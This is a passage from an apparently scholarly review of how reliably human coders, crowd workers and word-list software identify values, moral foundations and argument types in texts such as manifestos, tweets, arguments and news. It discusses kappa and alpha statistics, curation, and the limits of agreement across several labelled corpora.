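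*Values in Presidential Inaugural Addresses* applies the model to less extreme material, the 50 inaugural addresses from George Washington to Ronald Reagan. Blind raters coded eight values, including freedom, equality, peace and religion, with reliabilities of 0.88 to 0.92, and the ratings reduced to two underlying dimensions. The researchers chose these values because they recur in inaugural addresses. Presidents also tend to name such values outright. Coders are unlikely to agree this closely on categories that are rare or that they have to infer.

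Coders had much more trouble when texts only hinted at values. General Research Corporation describes a project in which Robert Angell's team compared American and Soviet periodicals written for elite groups, such as military officers and intellectuals. The coders placed passages on 42 value dimensions, each with four to six positions. Angell estimated that reaching 90% reliability would take months of training. Once coders agreed that a passage was about a dimension, they had little difficulty agreeing on its position. Detection limited their agreement, because they could not settle whether a passage took a position at all or made only a "veiled and uncertain reference" to one. Robert North's team, which coded documents from the diplomatic crisis of 1914, also needed months of training to get reliabilities above 0.50.

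### Party manifestos and a master coding

Political scientists have done more to test coders against a trusted standard. The Comparative Manifesto Project has coders divide each party's election manifesto into short statements and assign each one to one of 56 categories. The categories describe policy preferences rather than values, but coders face the similar task of choosing from a long list with overlapping entries. Usually only one coder has handled each manifesto, so the published data contain almost no information about how often a second coder would have disagreed.

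In a 2012 study, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit asked trained coders to code sample manifestos for which the Comparative Manifesto Project had already published a master coding. They measured how far the coders agreed with one another and which categories they confused with one another. They concluded that misclassification was serious and systemic, that it affected the project's widely used left-right scale, and that the project should simplify its categories.

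Coding mistakes can shrink the differences between parties on the left-right scale even when coders have no political bias. A party's score is the percentage of its statements in right-wing categories minus the percentage in left-wing ones. Suppose 60% of a party's statements are right-wing and 20% are left-wing, for a score of +40. If coders mistake a fifth of each kind for the other, they will report 52% and 28%, for a score of +24. At the same error rate, a party with 30% right-wing and 50% left-wing statements will move from −20 to −12. The true gap between the two parties is 60 points, but the reported gap is 36. Coding more manifestos would not remove this error, because the mistakes pull every party toward the centre.

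Researchers disagree about how large the other errors in these data are. In *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, McDonald and Budge examine two earlier estimates of the random error and find that one strongly overstates the reliability of the data while the other understates it. They describe the project's estimates as robust and valid across many applications, and offer their own method of calculating overall reliability. But their method addresses non-systematic error, which scatters scores around the right value, and a scale with very little of this error can still place every party too close to the centre.

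An alternative is to replace the expert with a crowd. Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, distributed political texts to large numbers of non-experts and got results comparable to those of experts. They also point out that expert coding is inherently hard to replicate, whereas other researchers can hire a new crowd and repeat the coding. This is good evidence that crowds can do the coding when the aim is to place a party on a policy scale. Such scores combine many judgments about many sentences, so the result is much weaker evidence about whether two members of the crowd would agree on one sentence.

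### Moral foundations in tweets

*Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, a later project on moral language by Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020), examines agreement on single texts. It presents 35,108 tweets on seven topics, labelled by 13 trained undergraduates. The categories come from moral foundations theory, which groups moral concerns into five pairs of a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. At least three coders labelled each tweet. They first decided whether it had any moral content, then which category fitted best, and then whether any others applied.

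The coding guide gives examples of why this is difficult. One message calls everything that is going on with abortion reprehensible. It is plainly moral, but the writer could be a secular liberal objecting to unfair limits on women's rights or a conservative Christian objecting to abortion as a violation of purity. In another message, the writer threatens to murder a dog because it is so cute, which refers to harm only if taken literally. Hoover and colleagues told coders to rely mainly on explicit signals and to infer what an author meant only when they had a strong case for doing so.

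The researchers report both ordinary kappa, in a version for several coders, and prevalence-adjusted kappa. These results are for two collections of about 5,000 tweets each, one about Black Lives Matter and one gathered to study hate speech. Each count is the number of tweets that received that label by majority vote.

| Category | Black Lives Matter: tweets | Kappa | Adjusted kappa | Hate speech: tweets | Kappa | Adjusted kappa |
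|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 321 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Harm | 1,037 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 195 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Fairness | 522 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Cheating | 876 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 80 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Loyalty | 523 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 47 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Betrayal | 169 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 52 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Authority | 276 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 29 | −0.10 | 0.57 |
| Subversion | 303 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 13 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
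| Purity | 108 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Degradation | 186 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 106 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

No ordinary kappa in the table reaches Krippendorff's lower boundary of 0.667. The adjusted kappas mostly reflect how rare a category is, though Hoover and colleagues consider them a sign that agreement is reasonably high. In the Black Lives Matter tweets, purity has the highest adjusted kappa and nearly the lowest ordinary one, while harm, the most common category, has the lowest adjusted kappa. In the hate speech collection, an adjusted kappa of 0.98 for purity means that two coders gave the same answer 99% of the time, but that answer was almost always no because there were only six purity tweets among nearly 5,000.

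The ordinary kappas for the hate speech tweets are not much more useful, because most categories had so few positive cases. The Black Lives Matter figures are much more informative, because every category had over a hundred cases. Judging by these figures, coders can recognize loyalty, authority and fairness moderately well in tweets on that subject, but purity and degradation poorly.

Detecting moral content was no easier than categorizing it. Kappa for the label "nonmoral" was 0.57 for tweets about the 2015 Baltimore protests, 0.32 for Black Lives Matter, and 0.02, barely above chance, for All Lives Matter. The same coding guide evidently works much better on some material than on other material, but different coders worked on different subsets, so the topic may not be the only cause.

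Unselected tweets would probably produce lower kappas. Moral language is rare on Twitter, so Hoover and colleagues used software to find the 500 tweets closest in wording to each of the ten categories within each topic. They also added 500 tweets with little resemblance to any category. This gave the coders more positive cases than a random sample would have, and probably more obvious ones.

The majority vote also hides some disagreement. A label counted as present if at least half of a tweet's coders chose it, so two votes out of four were enough. Most of the tweets about the 2016 US presidential election had four coders. Of the 2,979 majority labels on those tweets that came from an even number of coders, 61% were ties. Anyone who trains or scores a classifier on these labels is therefore counting ties as present.

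In some of their work, the researchers also asked coders to name the main moral concern in a text. Coders agreed well enough on which concerns were present but far less on which was the main one, and the guide now recommends coding only presence or absence. Researchers have since built a similar corpus from Reddit, partly because earlier corpora covered only Twitter.

### Word lists

Word counts are repeatable, but someone has to judge which words belong on the list. General Research Corporation warned in 1968 that purely quantitative methods tend to be very reliable but harder to interpret than methods that also account for context.

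An early list had only three words for each of Schwartz's ten values. Its developers applied it to American newspapers from 1900 to 2000 and found that words for the same value tended to occur together. *Validation of the Serbian Value Lexicon* (2023) follows the same approach in Serbian. Because lists this short miss most references to values, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues built a much longer one in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*.

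The researchers started with 3,749 words from an existing map of values and their synonyms, 271 words from Schwartz's questionnaires, and the 20,000 most common words in a large collection of web text. At least two experts sorted each word into one of the ten values. The researchers dropped words that the experts thought irrelevant or could not agree on, which left 2,570. Because the disputed words were dropped, the finished list doesn't show how often the experts disagreed.

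The researchers then checked which of the words for each value occurred together in fiction, personal blogs, political blogs and essays. A word stayed on the list only if it fitted its value statistically in at least two of these four collections. This cut the list to 1,068 words, which they tested on the halves of the collections they had set aside, along with Facebook posts and some newer fiction.

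A text's score for a value depends on how often it uses that value's words, compared with value words in general. The list includes positive and negative words, so "safe" and "danger" both count toward security. The score therefore measures how much a writer refers to a value, on the assumption that people refer more to what they consider important. A writer who complains that everyone is obsessed with danger will also score high on security.

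The words for each value were very consistent with one another, with an average coefficient of 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. This is weaker support than it sounds, because words can occur together when they share a topic. A blog post about a funeral may contain "church", "prayer" and "faith" even if its author is just describing the day.

The scores were much less stable over time. Ponizovskiy and colleagues compared posts that 1,235 bloggers wrote in 2003 and 2004, typically eight months apart. After adjusting for how much each blogger used value words overall, the average correlation between the two years was 0.32, ranging from 0.16 for power to 0.63 for tradition. The same software scored both years, and the bloggers' values are unlikely to have changed that much, so the scores probably depended heavily on what people were writing about.

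The researchers also compared the scores with the writers' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire. In essays where people had been asked to write about their values, scores and answers correlated significantly for seven of the ten values, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.31. In Facebook posts they correlated significantly for six, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.16. Even a correlation of 0.31 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in people's answers. Power, security and conformity showed no significant correlation in either collection. In the essays, people who used many benevolence words were more likely to rate conformity highly than benevolence.

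Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that writers may express benevolence partly because others approve of it and avoid expressing power because others don't. They recommend treating references to values in text as a separate measure that complements questionnaires. This is reasonable, since a questionnaire doesn't establish which values a text expresses. But it also means that a researcher can't tell from the weak correlations whether the software misread the text or the author wrote something that doesn't reflect their priorities. A direct check would compare the scores with labels from people who read the same passages, but the validation did not include one.

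The scores correlated as expected with those from other word lists. Benevolence scores, for instance, rose with the use of words about family. But agreement between two word lists is weak evidence of validity, because the lists may share words and will miss the same ironies.

Word lists can give misleading scores when a word's meaning depends on context, as may have happened with American party platforms. Republican platforms from 1960 to 2016 contained more references to self-direction than Democratic ones, although in surveys people who value self-direction tend to hold left-wing views, if not very consistently. The researchers think that words like "freedom" and "liberty" may serve in these platforms to defend existing arrangements, for example on gun ownership, a use closer to tradition than to self-direction. They also warn that "act", which they list under self-direction, would distort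 an analysis of plays. Rerunning the software would not reveal such errors, because it would produce the same score.

Accounting for context takes more than adding a few rules. In a preliminary test on the essays, the researchers adjusted for words such as "not", "very" and "but". This lowered the average correlation with people's own answers from 0.16 to 0.14, though it raised the correlation slightly for the three values that had matched worst.

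Hoover and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict human coders' majority vote from counts of words in the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a similar list. Across all the tweets, F1 scores ranged from 0.30 for purity to 0.51 for care. These scores are poor, but pairs of human coders did not agree well about purity either, so the word list only partly explains them.

### What training can fix

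The usual remedy for low agreement is to train the coders, find out where they disagree, revise the codebook (the written instructions) and have them code again. This works well when coders have understood the instructions differently. If one coder thinks "danger" should count toward security and another thinks only praise of safety should, a sentence added to the codebook will settle it. Revision works less well for the message about abortion, because the coders can't learn from a rule what its author had in mind. A rule requiring them all to choose fairness could raise their agreement, but they would know no more about the author.

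Hoover and colleagues make a similar objection in their guide. They argue that low consensus among trained coders may mean the link between a text and a moral foundation is weak or even illusory, and that training should "stop short of fabricating agreement". They had coders discuss disagreements early on and sometimes change their labels, but discouraged shortcuts that would raise agreement but compromise a coder's own judgment. This choice partly explains their low kappas and makes them hard to compare with those of a team that kept training until it passed a threshold.

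In *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) describe a common practice in which researchers improve their coding until agreement reaches an arbitrary threshold, resolve the remaining disagreements arbitrarily, and then ignore them in the analysis. They show that this can produce severely biased estimates. A team that keeps testing on new small samples may also eventually pass the threshold by luck, without having improved, especially when the values are rare.

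Undocumented training, which Krippendorff warns against, can also leave coders with habits that outsiders don't share. Suppose a team agrees in a meeting that any mention of prayer counts as purity, but nobody adds the rule to the codebook. Two members each mark 50 of 1,000 tweets as purity, with 45 in common, for a kappa of 0.89. An outsider who has read only the codebook marks ten, all among the first member's 50. Kappa between the outsider and the first member is 0.32.

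Some coding habits come from the coders' own politics and values. Ten of the 13 coders of the Twitter corpus placed themselves on the liberal side, one in the middle and two on the conservative side. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for purity. People who attach little importance to purity may overlook it in a tweet, or notice it only in its most religious forms. Hoover and colleagues did not test whether this happened, but they published the coders' answers so that others could check.

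In an older example, General Research Corporation asked first-year student nurses to state their values, then had other first-year students and senior nurses sort the statements into categories they devised themselves. The students produced idealistic and perfectionist categories, while the senior nurses produced pragmatic ones about efficiency. Professional classifiers tended to be more reliable than people from the group under study, but the corporation accepted the lower reliability because it wanted to know how group members understood their own values. Training everyone to use the professionals' categories would have improved agreement but lost that information.

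Adding coders is a good remedy for mistakes that each coder makes independently. If researchers average the ratings of *k* coders, and ρ is the reliability of one coder, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If a single coder's reliability is 0.40, the combined ratings of two coders reach 0.57 and those of five reach 0.77. The gain matters because unreliable ratings make real relationships look weaker. A true correlation of 0.30 between a rating and a perfectly measured trait will appear as about 0.23 with two such coders and 0.26 with five. *Enhancing Replicability and Reproducibility in Observational-Coding Research*, a recent tutorial, uses these formulas to plan studies. In its example, a study with two coders and about 158 participants has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30. With error-free ratings,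 about 85 participants would be enough.

The tutorial assumes that coders are interchangeable, but this may be true only within a team. If five coders all count prayer as purity, their average will be very stable but will still count every prayer as purity. To check for such shared habits, researchers can give the final codebook and new texts to people who did not attend the training, and publish how well they agree with the team on the first attempt. If this agreement is much lower than the agreement within the team, the codebook is missing something the trained coders know, and the texts that the two groups code differently should show what it is.

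## Corpora labelled with Schwartz's values by crowd workers and experts

Software that detects values has to learn from texts that people have labelled, usually thousands of them. Two projects have built such collections using Schwartz's values. A group of German computer scientists paid crowd workers to label short arguments. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, recruited scholars who study values, trained them together, and had them label news articles and party manifestos. Both projects report an alpha of about 0.49, but the figures measure different things.

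### Yes-or-no answers about 54 values

*Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) describes Webis-ArgValues-22, a collection of 5,270 arguments. Of these, 5,020 come from an IBM dataset of reasons that crowd workers wrote for and against positions on 71 controversial topics. The other 250 come from African, Chinese and Indian websites. Three workers judged each argument against 54 values, for a total of about 850,000 yes-or-no answers.

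The workers answered a question about each of 54 concrete phrases, such as "have wealth" or "be polite", rather than choosing from the 20 broad categories. The researchers took these phrases from established value surveys. Workers saw the argument presented as something a person had said, then the question "If asked 'Why is that good?', might this be their justification?", followed by a candidate justification such as "Because it is good to have wealth." The researchers told workers that one to five values were typical and that they should avoid marking more than ten.

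The word "might" in this question lets workers say yes whenever they can easily imagine a speaker giving that justification, even if little in the text points to it. Some workers will be stricter than others, and they have no way of knowing how strict to be. They also worked fast, spending an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds per argument, or about three seconds per value. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of handling 54 values at once, and found that workers sometimes confused values despite the descriptions.

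All the workers were in the United States. The researchers gave them a few trial tasks, checked the results by hand, and chose 27 of them to label most of the arguments. The agreement figure therefore comes from a screened group, and unscreened workers given the same instructions might agree less.

### One argument about austerity

One argument in the collection supports the conclusion "We should adopt an austerity regime" with the premise "An austerity regime will help to reduce the deficit of the country". Its final labels are "have no debts", "have a stable society" and "be responsible".

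Each of these is a plausible answer to "Why is that good?", but "be self-disciplined" is about as plausible, since austerity is a form of restraint. A worker who thinks deficits lead to higher taxes might also accept "have a comfortable life". A stricter worker might accept only "have no debts", because the premise mentions nothing except the deficit. These workers would disagree without being careless, because they would differ in how much of the speaker's reasoning they were willing to fill in.

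The labels fit the argument less well once the researchers merge the 54 values into 20 categories. Each value belongs to one category, and an argument gets the category of every value it is labelled with. "Have a stable society" falls under societal security, which fits. "Have no debts" falls under personal security, although the argument is about a country's debt. "Be responsible" falls under "benevolence: dependability", which concerns being reliable towards people close to oneself. Three workers could agree on all three values and still produce two category labels that most readers of the argument would reject.

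Merging removes some disagreements between similar values, but it also makes some categories easier to assign by mistake than others, because one yes is enough to assign a category and some categories cover more phrases. Personal security covers five phrases and hedonism only one. If workers wrongly said yes to each phrase 1% of the time, independently of the others, they would wrongly assign personal security to almost 5% of arguments and hedonism to 1%. The published alphas measure agreement on the 54 values, not on the 20 categories that the 2023 SemEval competition used.

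### From three answers to one label

The researchers merged the three workers' answers with MACE, a program that estimates each worker's reliability from the pattern of answers and weights their votes accordingly. They ran it separately for each value, so the same worker's answers could carry a lot of weight for health and little for tradition. This protects the labels from careless workers better than a simple majority vote would, but not from a misreading that most workers share, because MACE relies only on their answers and tends to give more weight to workers who agree. The researchers then shortened the lists of the 48 arguments that still had more than ten values, leaving five to seven values each.

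Alpha averaged 0.49 over the 54 values. At that alpha, if two workers each mark a value in 8% of arguments, which is about the average frequency, the second marks roughly 53% of the arguments that the first marked. Kiesel and colleagues do not report alpha for each value, and it may differ greatly between values, even common ones. In the final labels, about ten of the 5,020 arguments from the IBM dataset have "be neat and tidy", and about 1,260 have "be just". Both values count equally towards the average, although an alpha based on about ten positive cases is very imprecise.

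Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2024), in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, extended the collection to 9,324 arguments. The new sources included comments from an EU consultation on the future of Europe, editorials from *The New York Times*, and the Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of Islamic sermons, letters and sayings. They asked the same question and rehired 13 of the 27 workers to label 4,780 new arguments. Several workers labelled each argument, so each worker labelled about 1,100 if they shared the work equally.

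Alpha for the new arguments was 0.41, so the workers' experience did not raise agreement. Some of the material was harder. Premises from the EU consultation were twice as long as those from the IBM dataset, and some of the religious texts had been translated via Farsi. But almost two thirds of the new arguments came from the same IBM dataset as before, so harder sources may explain only part of the drop. The two alphas may also not be exactly comparable, because the earlier one is an average over values, while Mirzakhmedova and colleagues describe theirs as overall agreement.

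One of the researchers, an expert on human values, reviewed 727 arguments on which workers had disagreed, about 8% of the collection, and decided their final labels. The review concentrated on the religious texts, the newspaper editorials and the cases where MACE's confidence was low.

After that review, eighteen arguments still had no value. Many of these are factual, such as one explaining that a vaccine has to travel on dry ice. But one from the Nahj al-Balagha has the conclusion "We should be kind to everyone" and a premise in favour of friendliness towards people inside and outside one's own religion, which is a clear appeal to care or tolerance. The workers may have spread their answers over several similar phrases, such as "be helpful", "be loving" and "be broadminded", so that none had enough support. If so, they detected a value but categorized it differently, which left the argument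 without a label.

### Experts with a shared guide

*ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) presents the Joint Research Centre's corpus of 2,354 news articles and 294 manifesto excerpts in nine languages, with 74,231 sentences in total. The 66 experts who labelled it came from fields such as social psychology and political science. They highlighted passages that expressed a value, assigned one or more of Schwartz's 19 values to each passage, and recorded whether the text showed the value as attained or constrained. Two experts labelled 82% of the texts, but 12% had only one, so agreement cannot be measured on those.

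The leader of each language group chose articles that looked likely to contain values, because only about a third of ordinary texts contain any. Agreement would probably be lower on unselected texts, as with the Twitter corpus of moral language.

The experts prepared far more thoroughly than the crowd workers. They read a guide, practised on flashcards, and all labelled the same speech by the president of the European Commission. The English set had 238 flashcards in four levels of difficulty. When the organizers could not agree on the answer to a flashcard, they revised or dropped it, so the practice material was clearer than real news. Language groups met regularly throughout the year-long project to discuss difficult cases, and the organizers added the solutions to the guide.

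Each expert labelled texts separately, but they had often discussed similar passages in meetings beforehand, which makes the agreement figures harder to interpret. By Krippendorff's standard, the figures reflect the group's shared habits as well as the written instructions.

### Sentences that express no value

*Values in News and Political Manifestos* (Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock and colleagues, 2024) gives the experts' rules, many of which concern what to leave unlabelled. A single word is not enough to express a value, however closely it is associated with one, and neither is a sentence that only explains how something works. Words such as "budget", "costs" and "growth" don't count as power over resources unless money is central to the sentence and serves as a reason for a decision. But any justification in a passage is enough to express a value, even if it isn't anyone's personal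 motive.

The experts also had to leave out values they could only infer. One example in the guide describes people who avoid certain neighbourhoods because the poverty and pollution there don't match their idea of Paris. The guide labels this as a constraint on societal security. An expert who adds hedonism has assumed that Paris stands for pleasure, which the sentence doesn't mention. Another example reports that officials referred Boris Johnson to the police over claims that involved hosting family and friends. The sentence is about the referral, so hedonism doesn't count there either, even though hosting friends may be enjoyable.

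Under these rules, the experts had to stay close to the words and look for the dominant value, whereas the crowd workers imagined what a speaker might say in defence of an argument. An expert who read the sentence about austerity would probably label it only as societal security, which in the guide includes economic stability. This expert and a crowd worker who marked three values could both have followed their instructions.

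Some labelling rules settle questions that the text leaves open. In one example, an association runs centres that oppose abortion and promote "the value of life". Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues label this as tradition, even when the sentence gives no sign that the association is religious, reasoning that most societies connect opposition to abortion with tradition. Without the rule, an expert could reasonably choose concern for the vulnerable, which may be how the association sees its own work. Agreement between two experts on "tradition" therefore shows that they know the rule, but is weak evidence that the sentence expresses tradition.

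Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues told the experts that the main aim was to train a classifier, that complete agreement was unrealistic, and that the software could learn even if the experts sometimes mixed things up. This is reasonable for random mistakes, but a rule like the one about abortion shifts every expert's labels in the same direction, and the classifier will learn it.

### Attained or constrained

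According to GESIS Methods Hub, a site about research software, a text is labelled as constraining a value if it describes a past, current or hypothetical situation that works against the value's fulfilment. For example, news about rising crime constrains security, while news about safer streets attains it.

Calls for change are harder to label. The guide labels "We need to do more to protect the environment" as attained because asking for protection helps to bring it about, even though the implied threat to the environment sounds like a constraint. It labels a sentence about evidence pointing to doom for the climate as constrained. Experts also had to ignore whether a claim was true, so a false report that vitamin C prevents COVID-19 counts as attaining personal security.

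"Attained" was the more common label for every value except security, partly because the instructions favoured it in ambiguous cases. Scharfbillig and colleagues report no separate agreement figure for this label, before or after curation (the final editing of the labels), so it is unclear whether experts could apply it more consistently than they could tell the values apart.

### Agreement by language

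Agreement on the values themselves varied widely. These figures date from before curation, and the ten-value column merges closely related values.

| Language | Experts | Alpha, 10 values | Alpha, 19 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 5 | 0.696 | 0.680 |
| French | 6 | 0.685 | 0.656 |
| Italian | 8 | 0.610 | 0.609 |
| Hebrew | 9 | 0.557 | 0.533 |
| Bulgarian | 5 | 0.495 | 0.473 |
| Turkish | 9 | 0.463 | 0.408 |
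| Dutch | 4 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| English | 10 | 0.409 | 0.371 |
| German | 10 | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| All | 66 | 0.546 | 0.486 |

Only the Greek group reaches Krippendorff's lower boundary of 0.667 with 19 values. With ten values, the French group does too. The two largest groups had the lowest agreement, but the Dutch group did little better with only four experts, so team size alone doesn't explain the differences. Flashcards in the experts' own language don't explain them either, since the English group had the largest set and the Greek group had none. Each group also read different newspapers and manifestos, so the effects of the team, the language and the texts can't be separated from the table.

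Merging the 19 values into ten raised alpha by only 0.06 overall and by 0.001 in Italian. Most of the confusion was therefore between values that were already separate in Schwartz's original list. In one example, an article argues that easing the tests for school bus drivers will provide more qualified drivers and get children to school safely. One expert labelled the passage societal security and the other labelled it universal concern for people's welfare. The guide separates the two by whether the motive is stability or care, but a sentence about children's safety can easily involve both.

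Scharfbillig and colleagues mention in a footnote that alpha stayed fairly stable in each language group throughout the project, even though the experts spent that year discussing hard cases and adding rules. If their disagreements had mostly come from gaps in the instructions, agreement should have risen. Perhaps each new article brought problems that earlier rulings did not cover. Or perhaps many sentences support more than one reading, a possibility that a later survey of social media posts examines directly.

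The article does not report alpha for individual values. Users of the corpus would need these figures because the values differ greatly in frequency. Societal security was the most common label, while hedonism, humility and tradition were rare, so the overall alpha mainly reflects how well experts agreed on the common values.

### Comparing experts with crowds

The experts' figure of 0.486 is close to the crowd workers' 0.49, but it leaves out most disagreements about detection. Scharfbillig and colleagues compared two experts' labels only where both had highlighted passages that shared at least half their words, so a sentence that only one expert highlighted did not count as a disagreement.

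Agreement can look much higher when it is measured only on sentences that both experts highlighted. Suppose two experts each highlight 40 of 100 sentences, with 25 in common, and give the same value to 14 of those 25. They agree on 56% of the shared sentences, which corresponds to an alpha of about 0.5 if chance agreement is 12%. But of the 40 sentences each expert highlighted, only 14, or 35%, have the same label from the other. An expert group that highlighted only obvious passages could also get a high alpha without being better at finding values. The crowd workers had to answer yes or no for every value in every argument, so they could not skip the less obvious cases.

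Other differences made agreement easier for the crowd workers. Their texts were short arguments, most of them written to justify a position, whereas a news article may report many people's reasons or none. The workers could also freely mark several values, while the experts were supposed to look for a dominant one. If two values are defensible labels for a passage, two workers can agree by marking both, but two experts who each pick one may choose differently.

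The number of values and the agreement coefficients also differ. The crowd's first alpha is the average of 54 alphas, one for each value's yes-or-no labels, so rare values count as much as common ones. The experts' alpha is calculated once across 19 categories, so common values dominate it. Converting one into the other would require the individual labels, and even then the two alphas would come from different texts.

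Citing a study of Russian social media by Milkova, Rudnev and Okolskaya, Scharfbillig and colleagues say that experts' alpha is usually only about 0.10 to 0.11 higher than non-experts'. If experts had the same lead on the arguments in the crowd collection, their alpha would be between 0.5 and 0.6, still below Krippendorff's lower boundary.

The better argument for using experts is that their labels may be more valid, because they know what Schwartz meant by each category. A scholar is unlikely to put a national deficit under personal security. This argument is plausible, but neither project tested it by giving experts and crowd workers the same texts. Scharfbillig and colleagues recommend comparing their experts' labels with those of lay people. They did check whether the experts' own values had influenced their labels, and found only weak and unsystematic associations.

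### What curation does

After two experts labelled a text, a more experienced expert, the curator, produced the final version. If both experts chose the same passage, value and attainment label, the software accepted their choice automatically, although the curator could still delete it. If they differed, the curator could choose one label, keep both, adjust the passage or discard it. Curators could also add a value that both experts missed. They consulted the guide and earlier decisions, and took difficult cases to project meetings.

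Curators also looked for inconsistencies across texts. They sorted the highlighted passages alphabetically to check whether near-identical wording had the same label. The team then translated passages into English and compared similar ones across languages. Their examples show how much experts had read into some sentences. A Greek report that the leaders of Ukraine and Britain had signed a trade agreement was labelled "conformity: interpersonal", the value of not upsetting other people, though another reader might well see no value in it.

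This process makes the corpus more consistent and should correct many slips and errors caused by forgotten rules. It doesn't show that independent coders would choose the same labels, because the curators saw the experts' labels before deciding. Alpha also can't be calculated after curation, because each passage has only one final decision.

Suppose two experts agree on 55 of 100 passages and a curator settles the other 45, leaving no disagreements in the finished file. A second curator with the same guide might settle 15 of the 45 differently, so that the two files match on 85 passages, or 30 differently, so that they match on 70. Someone who has only the first file cannot tell which figure is closer to the agreement the two curators would actually reach.

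Curators may differ because their instructions have been described in two ways. Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues told them to keep both values when both were justified, rather than force a single one. In their example, "The traditional method to produce honey is much better for the environment" can keep both nature and tradition. Scharfbillig and colleagues describe a stronger preference for one dominant value, with several kept only where the distinction was unclear. A curator who followed the first description would keep more labels than one who followed the second.

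The Commission's project page, Knowledge4Policy's *ValuesML*, calls the result a "gold standard dataset". Scharfbillig and colleagues more cautiously call the labels "theory-guided, context-sensitive approximations rather than definitive classifications", which fits the evidence better. A classifier that matches these labels reproduces this team's interpretation of Schwartz's theory, which is useful to researchers who want that interpretation.

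The researchers also tested the curated labels against Schwartz's theory, which predicts that neighbouring values will often appear in the same sentence and opposing values rarely. Some pairs fit this prediction. Hedonism and stimulation occur together 1.42 times as often as their overall frequencies would suggest, and universalism and achievement only 0.43 times as often. But the ratio is 0.33 for tradition and conformity, which are neighbours, and 0.73 for tradition and self-direction, which conflict. The preference for a dominant value may explain this, since an expert who hesitates between tradition and conformity will usually mark just one of them. In that case, the test would reveal little about whether the labels are right.

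The results for political parties look more convincing. Conservative parties score highest on tradition, ecological parties on protecting nature, and liberal parties on self-direction. These scores come from a classifier trained on the corpus and are averages over many manifesto sentences. They suggest that the labels contain real information about values, although an average can be accurate even when many of the labels it is based on are wrong.

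## Telling values apart from policies, rules, goals and slogans

The crowd workers and experts who applied Schwartz's list had to decide which values a text expresses. Anyone who reads public comments about AI also has to decide whether a comment states a value or instead a policy, a rule, a goal or a slogan. Researchers who study arguments and propaganda have given coders similar tasks, but they designed their categories for other purposes. A coder can therefore apply a category called "value" or "slogan" well and still be poor at telling these types of statement apart.

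### Value judgements in public comments

When the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was preparing a rule on debt collection, members of the public discussed it on the website Regulation Room. About 64% of the comments came from consumers and 22% from debt collectors. In *A Corpus of eRulemaking User Comments for Measuring Evaluability of Arguments*, Park and Cardie build the Cornell eRulemaking Corpus by dividing 731 of these comments into 4,931 sentences and clauses and giving each one a type.

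| Type | What it covers | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | A judgement that makes no specific claim about what should be done | 2,182 | "the double penalty against the consumer is certainly unfair" |
| Testimony | The writer's own state or experience | 1,117 | "We receive repeated calls trying to get contact information" |
| Policy | A proposal for a specific course of action | 815 | "Set up a system where the consumer is on equal footing" |
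| Fact | A claim that objective evidence could verify | 785 | A certain process usually takes two years or more |
| Reference | A citation or link | 32 | A link to a page about credit scores |

Park and Cardie wanted to identify claims that lack the support a reader needs to evaluate them. A link can back up a factual claim, for instance, but a value judgement or a policy needs a reason.

Two annotators chose the types independently, and a third resolved their disagreements. Alpha was 0.648, just below Krippendorff's lower boundary of 0.667. If each annotator chose the types about as often as they appear in the final labels, the two disagreed on roughly a quarter of the units.

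Most of these disagreements were between value and testimony or between value and fact. Annotators found it hard to separate value from testimony when a story ran over several sentences and some of them were opinions about what had happened. They found it hard to separate value from fact when one sentence contained both, as in "Unfortunate, but yes they are allowed to deny due process", because they had to decide whether the writer mainly meant to express a feeling or report a fact. Park and Cardie point out that smaller units would solve this, because "unfortunate" could have its own label, but dividing the text automatically would be harder.

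Park and Cardie use "value" much more broadly than Schwartz does. One of the examples is a remark that somebody's system is more complex than the debt industry would need, which is an evaluation but would be hard to place on Schwartz's circle. The complaint about an unfair double penalty does point to something people care about. Both count as value judgements under their definition, so the alpha of 0.648 reflects how well annotators separated judgements from facts, experiences and proposals. It is weak evidence about whether annotators could recognize what a writer cares about.

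The types are also unevenly distributed. *Multi-Task Attentive Residual Networks for Argument Mining* (2021), which uses the corpus to train software, lists this imbalance among the corpus's challenges. A program that labelled every unit a value judgement would be right about 44% of the time.

Policies were probably easier to recognize, since Park and Cardie do not mention them among the main confusions. Proposals usually contain a word such as "should" or "ought", and the definitions resolve the overlap by classifying any judgement about what should be done as a policy. This rule would do little to separate comments about AI, because nearly every comment that begins with "The AI should" would probably be a policy.

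The corpus also has no category for goals, norms or slogans, although some of the statements it labels as policies would fit one. "Set up a system where the consumer is on equal footing" is grammatically an instruction, but equal footing is a state the writer wants to bring about, which makes it a goal. The statement may also express a concern for fairness. The annotators could agree that it was a policy without considering whether it expressed a goal or a value.

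### Slogans as a propaganda technique

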